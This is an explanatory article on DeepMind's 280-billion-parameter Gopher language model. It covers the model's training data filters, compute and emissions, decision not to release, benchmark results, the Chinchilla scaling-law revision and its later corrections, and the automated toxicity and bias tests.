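# DeepMind's Gopher (2021): the 280-billion-parameter language model and its taxonomy of social risks

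## How Gopher was built and why it stayed inside DeepMind

DeepMind, a London artificial-intelligence company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, in November and December 2020. It described the model publicly on 8 December 2021 but never released it. On the same day it published two companion papers, a taxonomy of 21 ethical and social risks of language models and a description of RETRO, a smaller model that looks up passages in a database while it predicts. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), the technical paper on Gopher, explains in more than a hundred pages how DeepMind built Gopher and five smaller models and how they performed on 152 tasks.

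### Predicting the next token

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what precedes it. The pieces are tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. Gopher works with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and on ordinary web pages one token covers a little over four characters. For every position in a text the program assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of the whole text is the product of the steps:

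P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁) × P(X₂ | X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and "model size" means how many there are. Training slightly adjusts the parameters after each batch of real text to raise the probability the model gives to the tokens that actually came next. Researchers measure this computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. To write text, the trained model picks a token from its predictions, appends it and repeats.

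In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 could attempt many tasks through few-shot prompting, in which a user put a few worked examples into the input and the model continued the pattern with no further training. Its performance also fitted an earlier finding that prediction error falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as models grow. Other companies followed with Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion). Tech Brew's *DeepMind releases trio of papers on large language models* (2021) described the rule of thumb at the time, that more parameters generally meant higher scores.

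Kahn (2021) reported in *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension* that several people at OpenAI thought ever-larger language models would eventually reach general intelligence. DeepMind's Oriol Vinyals was less enthusiastic, calling scale one part of "a broader portfolio of approaches". In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 277*, Clark described Gopher as DeepMind's response to GPT-3.

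### Six models on one recipe

All six models in the Gopher family are Transformers, the same network design as GPT-3. Each Transformer layer first combines information from earlier positions in the text, a step called attention, and then processes each position separately.

| Parameters | Layers | Width | Attention heads | Peak learning rate | Tokens per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 8 | 512 | 16 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.25 million |
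| 117 million | 12 | 768 | 12 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.25 million |
| 417 million | 12 | 1,536 | 12 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.25 million |
| 1.4 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.25 million |
| 7.1 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 million |
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 80 | 16,384 | 128 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 million, later 6 million |

Gopher's 80 layers, each with a width of 16,384, account for most of its parameters. A standard Transformer layer holds about 12 × width² parameters, so 80 of them hold roughly 258 billion. Much of the remainder is probably used to encode positions. DeepMind changed OpenAI's older GPT-2 design in two ways. Gopher encodes the distance between tokens instead of each token's absolute position, which allows tests on texts longer than those in training. It also uses RMSNorm, a simpler way of keeping the numbers in each layer within range.

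DeepMind trained each of the six models on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3, in sequences of 2,048 tokens (around 1,500 words). It overturned that choice of token count in 2022 with Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on far more text. Because the six models shared their data and token count, Rae and colleagues could attribute differences between them to size and the compute that comes with it.

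Gopher's parameters and the running statistics used to train them occupy 2.5 tebibytes, but each core of Google's TPUv3 chips has only 16 gibibytes of memory. DeepMind therefore split the model across many chips within a 1,024-chip "pod" and passed work along a pipeline between pods.

### MassiveText

DeepMind assembled its own training collection, MassiveText, during 2020. It holds 2.35 billion documents and about 2.35 trillion tokens, of which Gopher's training used 12.8%. Leaving code aside, 99% of the text is English. The sources did not contribute in proportion to their size:

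| Source | Tokens available | Share of training | Tokens drawn (of 300 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb (web pages) | 506 billion | 48% | 144 billion |
| Books | 560 billion | 27% | 81 billion |
| C4 (an existing web collection) | 182 billion | 10% | 30 billion |
| News | 676 billion | 10% | 30 billion |
| GitHub (computer code) | 422 billion | 3% | 9 billion |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 2% | 6 billion |

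The model trained on Wikipedia more than once but on only about a fiftieth of the code. The team set the shares of Wikipedia and code by hand and compared seven mixtures of the other four sources by their prediction error on four test collections. More books in the mixture improved results on a test drawn from novels, and more C4 did the same on C4. The team kept a mixture that did well on all four tests.

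DeepMind filtered every source for English and removed documents that closely resembled its test material. It processed MassiveWeb, the largest source, much more heavily. It first removed sexually explicit pages with Google's SafeSearch filter, which the team preferred to lists of banned words because earlier research had found that such lists discard harmless pages about minority groups. A custom program then extracted the running text from each page's code. DeepMind next applied what later researchers call the "Gopher rules".

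| Measure | A page stays in if the value is |
|---|---|
| Length | 50 to 100,000 words |
| Mean word length | 3 to 10 characters |
| Hash signs per word; ellipses per word | at most 0.1 each |
| Lines that start with a bullet point | at most 90% |
| Lines that end in an ellipsis | at most 30% |
| Words with at least one letter | at least 80% |
| Stop words | at least two of *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with* |
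| Duplicate lines; duplicate paragraphs | at most 30% each |
| Characters inside duplicate lines; inside duplicate paragraphs | at most 20% each |
| Characters in the most frequent 2-, 3- or 4-gram | at most 20%, 18% or 16% |
| Characters in all repeated 5- to 10-grams | at most 15% for 5-grams, one point less at each step, 10% for 10-grams |

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The stop-word rule catches pages that look like English but contain no coherent sentences. The repetition rules remove junk, and they were also meant to make the model less likely to get stuck repeating itself, as language models of the time tended to do. The team suspected that repetitive training text was partly a cause.

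The team then removed near-duplicates across different pages. For each pair of documents, the team estimated the Jaccard similarity of their 13-grams, which is the number of 13-grams the two share divided by the number that occur in either. If the similarity was above 0.8, they deleted one of the pair at random. They applied the same step to books, news and C4, but not to Wikipedia or GitHub.

To test these steps, Rae and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 5-gigabyte samples taken after successive stages. The quality rules greatly reduced prediction error on three test collections, and deduplication reduced it further. The researchers suspected that the test understated the benefit of deduplication, because a small sample contains fewer duplicates.

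A common alternative was to train a classifier on "good" text, such as Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users had linked to, and keep whatever resembled it. DeepMind decided against this because such a classifier could favour one demographic group or erase dialects from the data. The worry about dialects is reasonable, but the 5-gigabyte experiment measured prediction error, so it doesn't show whether simple rules preserved dialects any better than a classifier would. The team also considered ranking pages by the probability an existing model assigned them, but repetitive text scores well on that measure, and running a model over so many documents takes a lot of computation.

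Rae and colleagues considered removing racist, sexist and otherwise abusive text from the training data but kept it for two reasons. Some applications need a model that has been trained on such text so that it can recognise it, and toxicity filters can introduce new biases against marginalised groups. The amount was also small by their measure, an automatic classifier that rated 0.8% of sampled passages as more likely toxic than not.

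### The later life of the rules

DeepMind kept MassiveText and the software behind it private, but it published every filtering threshold, so other groups could copy them and still do. *AICC* (2025), which compares ways of extracting text from web pages, applies the Gopher rules to both of its collections so that filtering cannot explain the difference between them. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) applies the quality rules near the start because they take little compute and shrink the data before steps that need more.

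DeepMind's filtering rules were written for English, but they have needed less adjustment for other languages than one might expect. *FineWeb2* (2025) keeps the limits on document length, symbols, bullet points and ellipses unchanged for every language, swaps in local stop words, and tunes the limits on word length and repetition. For Thai, *Mangosteen* (2025) identifies only the rule on median word length, a variant inherited from the English collection Dolma, as needing investigation; the others carry over directly. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepMind's rules removed about 20% of documents from a Portuguese collection, while the rules behind C4 removed about 43%.

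Even so, the filtering may remove too much. *CuraWeb* (2026) recalibrates several of the document-level thresholds and drops some rules that carried a high risk of removing good pages, but keeps DeepMind's repetition limits. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) question filtering more fundamentally in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and made five filtered versions of it. Gopher's repetition filter alone kept 45.3% of the sample, and the stop-word filter kept 50.4%. They then trained models of increasing size, for increasing lengths of time, on the original sample and each filtered version. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more, given enough training, did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions. The repetition-filtered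 version was not among the best two at any level of compute.

DeepMind's experiment had a different setup, which could explain why its result seems to contradict this one. DeepMind compared samples of equal size, 5 gigabytes each, so filtering did not reduce the amount of training text. Mohri and colleagues let each filter shrink a fixed pool, so the models given filtered data trained on a smaller text many times over. Gopher's training was closer to DeepMind's comparison, because even after filtering there was almost eight times as much text as the model used. For the entire archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that training without filters could give better results from about 10³⁰ FLOP, more than a million times the compute used to train Gopher.

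### Compute and emissions

A standard approximation gives the cost of a training run as 6 × parameters × tokens. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token when the model predicts, and in about twice that much arithmetic when training works out how to adjust it. For Gopher:

6 × (280 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP

Rae and colleagues report 6.31 × 10²³ FLOP, a quarter more than the formula gives, mainly because Gopher's chips lacked the memory to store every layer's intermediate results, called activations. Training needs the activations a second time when it adjusts the parameters, so the chips computed many of them again. The paper puts this extra computation at 33%, which only roughly matches the difference. For the 7.1-billion-parameter model, which needed no recomputation, the formula matches the reported figure of 1.28 × 10²² FLOP.

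The paper's estimate of 380 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent is easy to rebuild. The inputs are 4,096 chips drawing 283 watts each, 920 hours of training (about 38 days), an overhead factor of 1.08 for cooling and other needs of the data centre in Georgia, and 0.33 tonnes per megawatt-hour of electricity:

- 4,096 × 283 W ≈ 1.16 MW
- 1.16 MW × 920 h ≈ 1,066 MWh
- 1,066 MWh × 1.08 ≈ 1,152 MWh
- 1,152 MWh × 0.33 t/MWh ≈ 380 t

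For comparison, the paper cites roughly 300 tonnes for a passenger jet's round trip between London and New York, and 552 tonnes for GPT-3. GPT-3 took less compute than Gopher, about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the same formula, so the chips and the power supply evidently mattered more here than model size. The 380 tonnes for Gopher cover only the final training run, not development work or failed attempts.

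### A rounding problem

To save memory and time, DeepMind stored the parameters of its two largest models in bfloat16, a format that uses 16 bits per number instead of the usual 32. Near the value 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/128 apart. A typical training adjustment is far smaller than that, so ordinary rounding erases it. DeepMind therefore used random rounding, which rounds up or down by chance, with the closer neighbour more likely, so that small adjustments should survive on average.

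After the run, the team found that random rounding had not been enough. Many parameters had gone long periods without changing, and performance had suffered. Tests on a 417-million-parameter model confirmed that random rounding performed worse than full precision. The tests also led to a fix: keeping a 32-bit copy of the parameters only for updates. This matched the performance of full precision and ran 1.4 times as fast.

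Rae and colleagues do not estimate how much performance Gopher itself lost to the flaw. The flaw also makes the models in the family harder to compare, because the four smallest kept 32-bit parameters and were unaffected. So the experiments on size, if anything, understate what the larger models gained.

### Publication without release

DeepMind announced Gopher about a year after training ended. The paper includes a model card, a standard form on which developers state what a model is for. Under intended users, DeepMind wrote: "DeepMind researchers. We will not make this model available publicly." The intended use is research, including work on fairness, safety and the limits of current language models. DeepMind warns against using the model for any downstream application without further safety and fairness measures, or to inform decisions "central to human life or flourishing". Outside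 researchers have therefore had to rely on DeepMind's own measurements of Gopher.

The card gives no reason for the decision. Elsewhere in the paper, Rae and colleagues list "controlled or staged release strategies" among the ways to reduce harm from language models in general, but they don't connect this to Gopher. They also accept a share of responsibility for safety in "applications where *Gopher* is deployed", so they had not ruled out every use outside the laboratory. In the public announcement, *Language modelling at scale*, Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) promised that DeepMind would "remain cautious and thoughtful", map out risks and research ways to reduce them, but they did not say why the model stayed in-house. The company had no commercial plans for it, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, then its vice president of research, told Kahn, "That's not the focus right now." These statements are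 compatible with both caution about misuse and a lack of commercial interest, and they don't establish which weighed more.

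## Training experiments: what size improved and what more data improved

Rae and colleagues tested the Gopher family on 152 tasks. Of these, 57 were multiple-choice exams from MMLU, each in a different subject, and 62 came from BIG-bench, a varied collection of tests. The other 33 covered reading comprehension, fact-checking, factual questions, common sense and text prediction. In most tasks, the researchers showed a model a question with its possible answers, usually after five solved examples, and counted the answer it rated most probable. The model did not write out any reasoning first.

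### Gopher against other models of 2021

Gopher beat the best published language model score on 100 of the 124 tasks that had one. The earlier models included GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG. On MMLU, Gopher answered 60.0% of questions correctly, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3, 25% for guessing and an estimated 89.8% for human experts. In 2021, 73 forecasters had predicted on average that the best score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023, so Gopher was ahead of their forecast.

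On RACE-h, a set of reading questions from high-school English exams, Gopher scored 71.6% and Megatron-Turing NLG 47.9%. The true gap is probably smaller. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022), DeepMind's later paper on Chinchilla, warns that Gopher's RACE-h scores are not comparable with those of GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG, whose developers used a different prompt. GPT-3's developers left the answer options out of the prompt and scored the full text of each one. When Rae and colleagues tried that format, their smaller models did better and Gopher did worse.

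Gopher trailed other companies' models on 8 of 19 text-prediction tests, most clearly on chat logs and mathematics problems, perhaps because its vocabulary splits numbers awkwardly. It did best on books and articles, and books made up 27% of its training text, compared with 16% of GPT-3's. GPT-3 beat Gopher on two tests of factual questions, and the team suspects that GPT-3's heavier use of Wikipedia explains one of these results. The models also differed in data and vocabulary, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of size.

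### What size improved

Comparing models within the Gopher family helps isolate the effect of size, because all six trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Rae and colleagues compared Gopher with the best of the five smaller models on each task, usually the one with 7.1 billion parameters. Gopher's score was more than 25% higher on 79 tasks, up to 25% higher on 57, and no higher on the remaining 16. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 26% correct counts as a 30% gain.

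| Task | 7.1 billion parameters | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| General Knowledge | 53.0% | 93.9% |
| Hindu Knowledge | 37.0% | 80.0% |
| RACE-h | 30.6% | 71.6% |
| College Biology | 27.1% | 70.8% |
| Astronomy | 28.9% | 65.8% |
| Elementary Mathematics | 26.2% | 33.6% |
| Logic Grid Puzzle | 31.0% | 35.1% |
| Mathematical Induction | 59.1% | 57.6% |
| Abstract Algebra | 28.0% | 25.0% |
| Temporal Sequences | 25.4% | 19.0% |

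Size helped most on tasks that required stored knowledge. Gopher did no better than guessing in abstract algebra and slightly worse than guessing in high-school mathematics, at 23.7%. Formal logic was an exception, with Gopher scoring 35.7% and no smaller model scoring above 26.2%. Still, Rae and colleagues concluded that for some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning "it is unlikely that *scale* alone will lead to performance breakthroughs".

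The fact-checking test FEVER consists of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences and labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Rae and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the probabilities a model gave to the three labels. Given only the claim, Gopher reached 50% accuracy across the three labels. It told supported from refuted claims 78% of the time, and that figure rose with model size. Accuracy in telling refuted claims from those without enough information stopped improving at about 1 billion parameters.

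The team thinks larger models hold more facts but don't reliably recognise when they lack one. That is plausible, though the test may explain part of the plateau. Annotators put a claim in the third group when they found no evidence in Wikipedia, which can't be determined from the claim's wording. When given the evidence along with the claim, Gopher reached 77.5%, slightly above the best system trained specifically for the task.

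DeepMind trained each model size only once, so the comparison across sizes doesn't show how much results would vary between runs. The family also has no model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, a 40-fold gap. Average accuracy on BIG-bench rose from 34.4% for the smallest model to 41.3% for the 7.1-billion-parameter model and 54.0% for Gopher, but without intermediate sizes it is impossible to tell whether the last rise was sudden or gradual. Some BIG-bench tests were also very small. All six models' scores on GRE Reading Comprehension are multiples of 1/22, so the test probably had 22 questions. If so, Gopher's apparent drop on it, from 50.0% to 27.3%, is a difference of five questions.

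Test questions may also have leaked into the training text. The team removed documents that resembled older tests, but not those that resembled MMLU, BIG-bench or the Pile (a public collection of texts used to test prediction), all of which it treats as newer than MassiveText. Leakage could exaggerate the benefit of size, since larger models tend to memorise more. The low-precision number format of the two largest models tends to understate that benefit.

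Prediction error fell along a fairly straight power law from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, but on many tests Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, improved less than expected from this trend. This turned out to be the most important limitation. Rae and colleagues suggested that either the power law bends at that size or Gopher had trained on too little text.

### Chinchilla: the same compute, spent differently

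In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that DeepMind had trained Gopher on far too little text. Gopher's 300 billion training tokens followed the practice of the time, which was based on a 2020 OpenAI study led by Jared Kaplan. That study recommended using a tenfold increase in compute mostly to make the model larger, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the advice partly to how Kaplan's team scheduled training. During training, the adjustments to a model's parameters shrink on a preset schedule. Kaplan's team used one schedule length for all its models and took some results from partway through. A model at that point has not yet had its smallest adjustments, so it does worse than one whose schedule ends there. Small computing budgets therefore seemed to need more data than they did, and the need for data seemed to grow slowly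 as budgets rose.

DeepMind's team trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways:

1. They trained models of each size with four schedule lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. For each of 1,500 levels of compute they then noted which run had the lowest error.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Small models had too little capacity and large ones got through too little text, so the error traced a valley whose lowest point marked the best size.
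3. They fitted a single formula to the final errors of all these runs.

The three methods estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, respectively. Kaplan's team had found an exponent of 0.73. An exponent of 0.5 means that size and data should grow in equal proportion. For Gopher's compute, the estimated best size was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. A 280-billion-parameter model would have been the right choice only with about 17 times the compute and 5.9 trillion tokens.

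The third method's formula is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of prediction error: the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the cost of a limited model and the third the cost of limited data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For the two models they give:

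- Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens): 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99
- Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens): 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Limited data thus added about five times as much to Gopher's loss as limited size did. The formula also gives the best split of compute between parameters and tokens. With compute fixed, 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens, so the size term shrinks by α% and the data term grows by β%. At the best split these changes cancel, so α × (size term) equals β × (data term). For Gopher these products are 0.018 and 0.070, which are far from equal.

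DeepMind already had enough text to fix this. MassiveText held 2.35 trillion tokens, and Chinchilla trained on the same collection in slightly different proportions, going through the web pages 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021), presented alongside Gopher, describes RETRO, a model that draws on more text in a different way, by searching a database of up to 2 trillion tokens. RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 on the Pile with 25 times fewer parameters.

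Chinchilla took about as much compute to train as Gopher but needs about a quarter as much to run. It also scored higher on nearly every capability test, though the two models' toxicity scores hardly differed.

| Test | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, average of 62 tasks | – | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h | not comparable | 71.6% | 82.3% |
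| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 71.2% | 61.3% | 72.3% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 29.9% | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common false answers) | – | 43.7% | 66.7% |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 70.2% | 70.1% | 74.9% |
| PIQA (common sense) | 81.0% | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four MMLU subjects and four BIG-bench tasks. Four of these eight involve mathematics or logic: college mathematics, formal logic, mathematical induction and logical arguments. So more data, like more parameters, did not reliably improve performance in mathematics and logic.

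The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the split between size and data, because DeepMind also changed the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, altered the vocabulary slightly and fixed Gopher's low-precision problem. In a trial with 680-million-parameter models, the new algorithm and the precision fix together clearly beat Gopher's setup. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two large runs to compare, with none at intermediate scales. They also warn that a model trained on four times as much text has had more chances to see test material, so they put less weight on text prediction than on tests such as MMLU and BIG-bench.

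### Repairs to the formula

The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed that the constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although DeepMind had used 20, which its first two methods supported. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, they recovered 240 data points from the coloured dots in one of the original paper's charts and fitted the formula again. The error arose because DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit even worse.

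The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these, limited size adds 0.050 to Gopher's loss and limited data adds 0.132, so data's contribution is less than three times that of size, down from nearly five times. For Chinchilla, the contributions are 0.081 and 0.075, and the two products in the balance condition are almost equal, at about 0.028. The correction therefore supports the split between size and data that DeepMind chose for Chinchilla.

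It also reduces the benefit that the formula predicts for that split, from 0.057 to 0.026. On the web pages in the Pile, Chinchilla beat Gopher by 0.024 bits per byte, or very roughly 0.07 in the formula's units. DeepMind fitted the formula to different text, so the figures needn't match, but the difference makes it more likely that some of Chinchilla's improvement came from the other changes to its training.

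The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has since held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper differed by up to 15.2% from those given by a standard formula, but the best ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts were used. Deliberately adding errors that distorted the counts of small and large models differently could make the ratio drift with compute, but the errors had to be sizable.

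Such estimates are still easy to get wrong. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They saw no law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models are very sensitive to these settings, which helps explain how the OpenAI and DeepMind studies could disagree so badly. Even with good tuning, small errors grow when researchers extrapolate to large models.

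### Why small models now train on so much text

Developers today often go far past 20 tokens per parameter. *Scaling Language Models* described a model with about one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists Meta's small Llama models at roughly 143 tokens per parameter in the first generation, 286 in the second and 1,875 in the third. By the standard approximation for training compute, the third-generation model cost only a little more to train than Gopher. The last two columns below apply the corrected formula:

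| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.050 | 0.132 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.081 | 0.075 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 0.173 | 0.032 |

The Llama row applies the formula far outside the range of the training runs it was fitted to, and Meta used different data. If the formula still holds, the small model is slightly worse than Gopher at predicting text. But producing a token takes about 2 × N FLOP, so the small model needs only a thirty-fifth as much compute per token. Chinchilla's rule minimises error for a given training budget and ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Once a model has processed about three times as many tokens in use as in training, running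 it has taken as much compute as training it. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives further practical reasons for departing from the rule: small models fit on ordinary hardware, and a developer can often increase the compute budget by training for longer.

The case for small models gets stronger when users let a model attempt a problem many times. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added the number of attempts to the formula and fixed the total compute used to run the model. A 7-billion-parameter model can make ten attempts with the compute a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one. Across eight tasks, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than Chinchilla's rule prescribes. The team trained models this way, and they beat models that followed the rule. The experiments used simple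 tasks and models below 1 billion parameters. The team also counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, but in practice this helps only if someone can identify the correct attempt.

### The doubt about mathematics

Language models have since become very good at mathematics. Benjamin Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that by September 2026 they had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems. Todd had predicted 32% by the end of 2026, even though he expected faster progress than most forecasters did.

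Rae and colleagues suggested that weak results in mathematics might point to a limit of large language models as an approach, which has proved wrong. Their narrower suggestion, that scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in mathematics, remains largely untested because developers changed their methods while they scaled up. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a study of small language models, describes how reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards became central after the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. In this method, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Current models also write out long chains of working before they answer, whereas Gopher had to choose an option immediately.

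Training compute has grown too, though by less than the change in results might suggest. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That limit is about 160 times the 6.31 × 10²³ FLOP DeepMind reported for Gopher. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

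## Automated tests for toxicity and bias

DeepMind also tested whether larger models in the Gopher family write more abusive text and repeat more stereotypes. Nearly all of these tests ran without human judges, so the results depend heavily on the classifiers and sentence templates used.

### Toxic prompts and toxic continuations

The main toxicity test used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings from English web pages. Rae and colleagues used a tenth of them as prompts, had each model write 25 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each, and scored the continuations with Perspective API. This free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. By Jigsaw's definition, a comment is toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive people out of a conversation.

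All six models wrote more toxic text after more toxic prompts, and the larger models matched the prompt's tone more closely. Average toxicity after toxic prompts therefore rose with model size, levelling off near 7.1 billion parameters. One prompt, with a toxicity score of 0.86, accused a politician of racism and sexism. The 44-million-parameter model continued it with garbled campaign news (0.10), while the 1.4-billion-parameter model added more insults (0.59). Part of the rise may come from larger models staying on topic.

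The paper's appendix gives a second measure, the chance that at least one of 25 outputs scores 0.5 or more. It shows no clear trend after either kind of prompt:

| Model | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| 117 million | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| 417 million | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 7.1 billion | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
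| Gopher | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| 1.4 billion, trained on C4 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.48 |

This measure is close to its ceiling for toxic prompts. If each continuation had a 10% chance of being toxic, at least one of 25 would be toxic about 93% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁵). Doubling the chance to 20% would raise that only to 99.6%, so the average can rise while this measure barely changes. The ceiling doesn't explain the column for non-toxic prompts, where the measure could rise much further but doesn't. The evidence that model size increases toxicity is therefore limited to toxic prompts.

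Training data affected toxicity at least as much as model size did. Without a prompt, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 0.19 when DeepMind trained it on MassiveText and 0.12 when DeepMind used C4, whose creators had filtered out profanity. That gap is as large as the range across the Gopher family, whose largest model is more than 6,000 times the size of its smallest. GPT-2 scored much higher than both, but it differed from DeepMind's models in more than its training data.

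Gopher did not amplify the toxicity of its training text. Its unprompted output had a mean toxicity score of 0.075, compared with 0.098 for the training text. DeepMind later ran the unprompted test on Chinchilla and reported a mean of 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher. The two published means for Gopher differ by 0.006, as do the means for Gopher and Chinchilla, so the test provides no real evidence that Chinchilla was more toxic.

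### What a Perspective score measures

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They point out that its scores don't correspond to how severe a comment is or how many people would object to it. The classifier also scores each text in isolation, with no information about who is speaking to whom, and it often misses hate that depends on background knowledge.

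There is little evidence that the scores track harm to people, so a high score is better read as a sign of rude wording. Jigsaw assumes in its definition that toxic comments drive readers away, but the review cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds made people spend less time there. On tweets from members of the US Congress, Perspective agreed poorly with human coders about which were uncivil, with an F1 score of at most 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement.

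The errors also affect some groups and languages more than others. Perspective too often flags African American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs as toxic. It gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97.

Jigsaw retrained the classifier without numbering the versions, which makes results from different years hard to compare. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, cutting the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Such an update could explain Gopher's two different means, but so could a new set of samples. Comparisons within the Gopher family are more reliable, provided DeepMind scored all six models at about the same time.

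Rae and colleagues already knew that their measures had several weaknesses. They used these measures because they were common in the field, and said explicitly that they were not recommending them as best practice. Researchers can repeat the test with the original tool, Perspective API, only until 31 December 2026, which its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service.

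### Recognising toxic text

Larger models were better at both producing and detecting toxicity. To test detection, DeepMind showed each model up to 20 labelled comments from a public dataset, CivilComments, and asked whether a further comment contained rude or hateful language. It scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The smaller models did about as well as guessing or worse, while Gopher reached about 0.76, still well below classifiers built for the purpose, such as Perspective, which has a reported AUC of 0.97.

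Gopher also made different mistakes about different groups. It had trouble telling harmless comments about Muslims from toxic comments on other subjects, and tended to label the harmless ones toxic. It tended to label toxic comments about atheists harmless. A website that used Gopher as a moderator would therefore have left up more toxic comments about some groups and removed more harmless comments about others.

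### The polite prompt

When asked a question directly, Gopher often continued with something like a blog post, because its training text contained many of those. To make it hold a conversation, DeepMind put about 800 tokens of text before the user's first message. This text described an assistant that was "respectful, polite and inclusive" and gave a sample conversation. DeepMind called the result Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, which had the same parameters as Gopher.

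The team then gave prompted versions of the models 2,000 questions from RealToxicityPrompts, 500 from each of four toxicity bands. This time toxicity did not rise with model size, and from 117 million parameters upwards it tended to fall slightly, except after the most toxic questions. This is probably because larger models follow a polite prompt more closely, just as they do a toxic one. Another team, led by Amanda Askell, found in 2021 that prompting had the same effect on its models.

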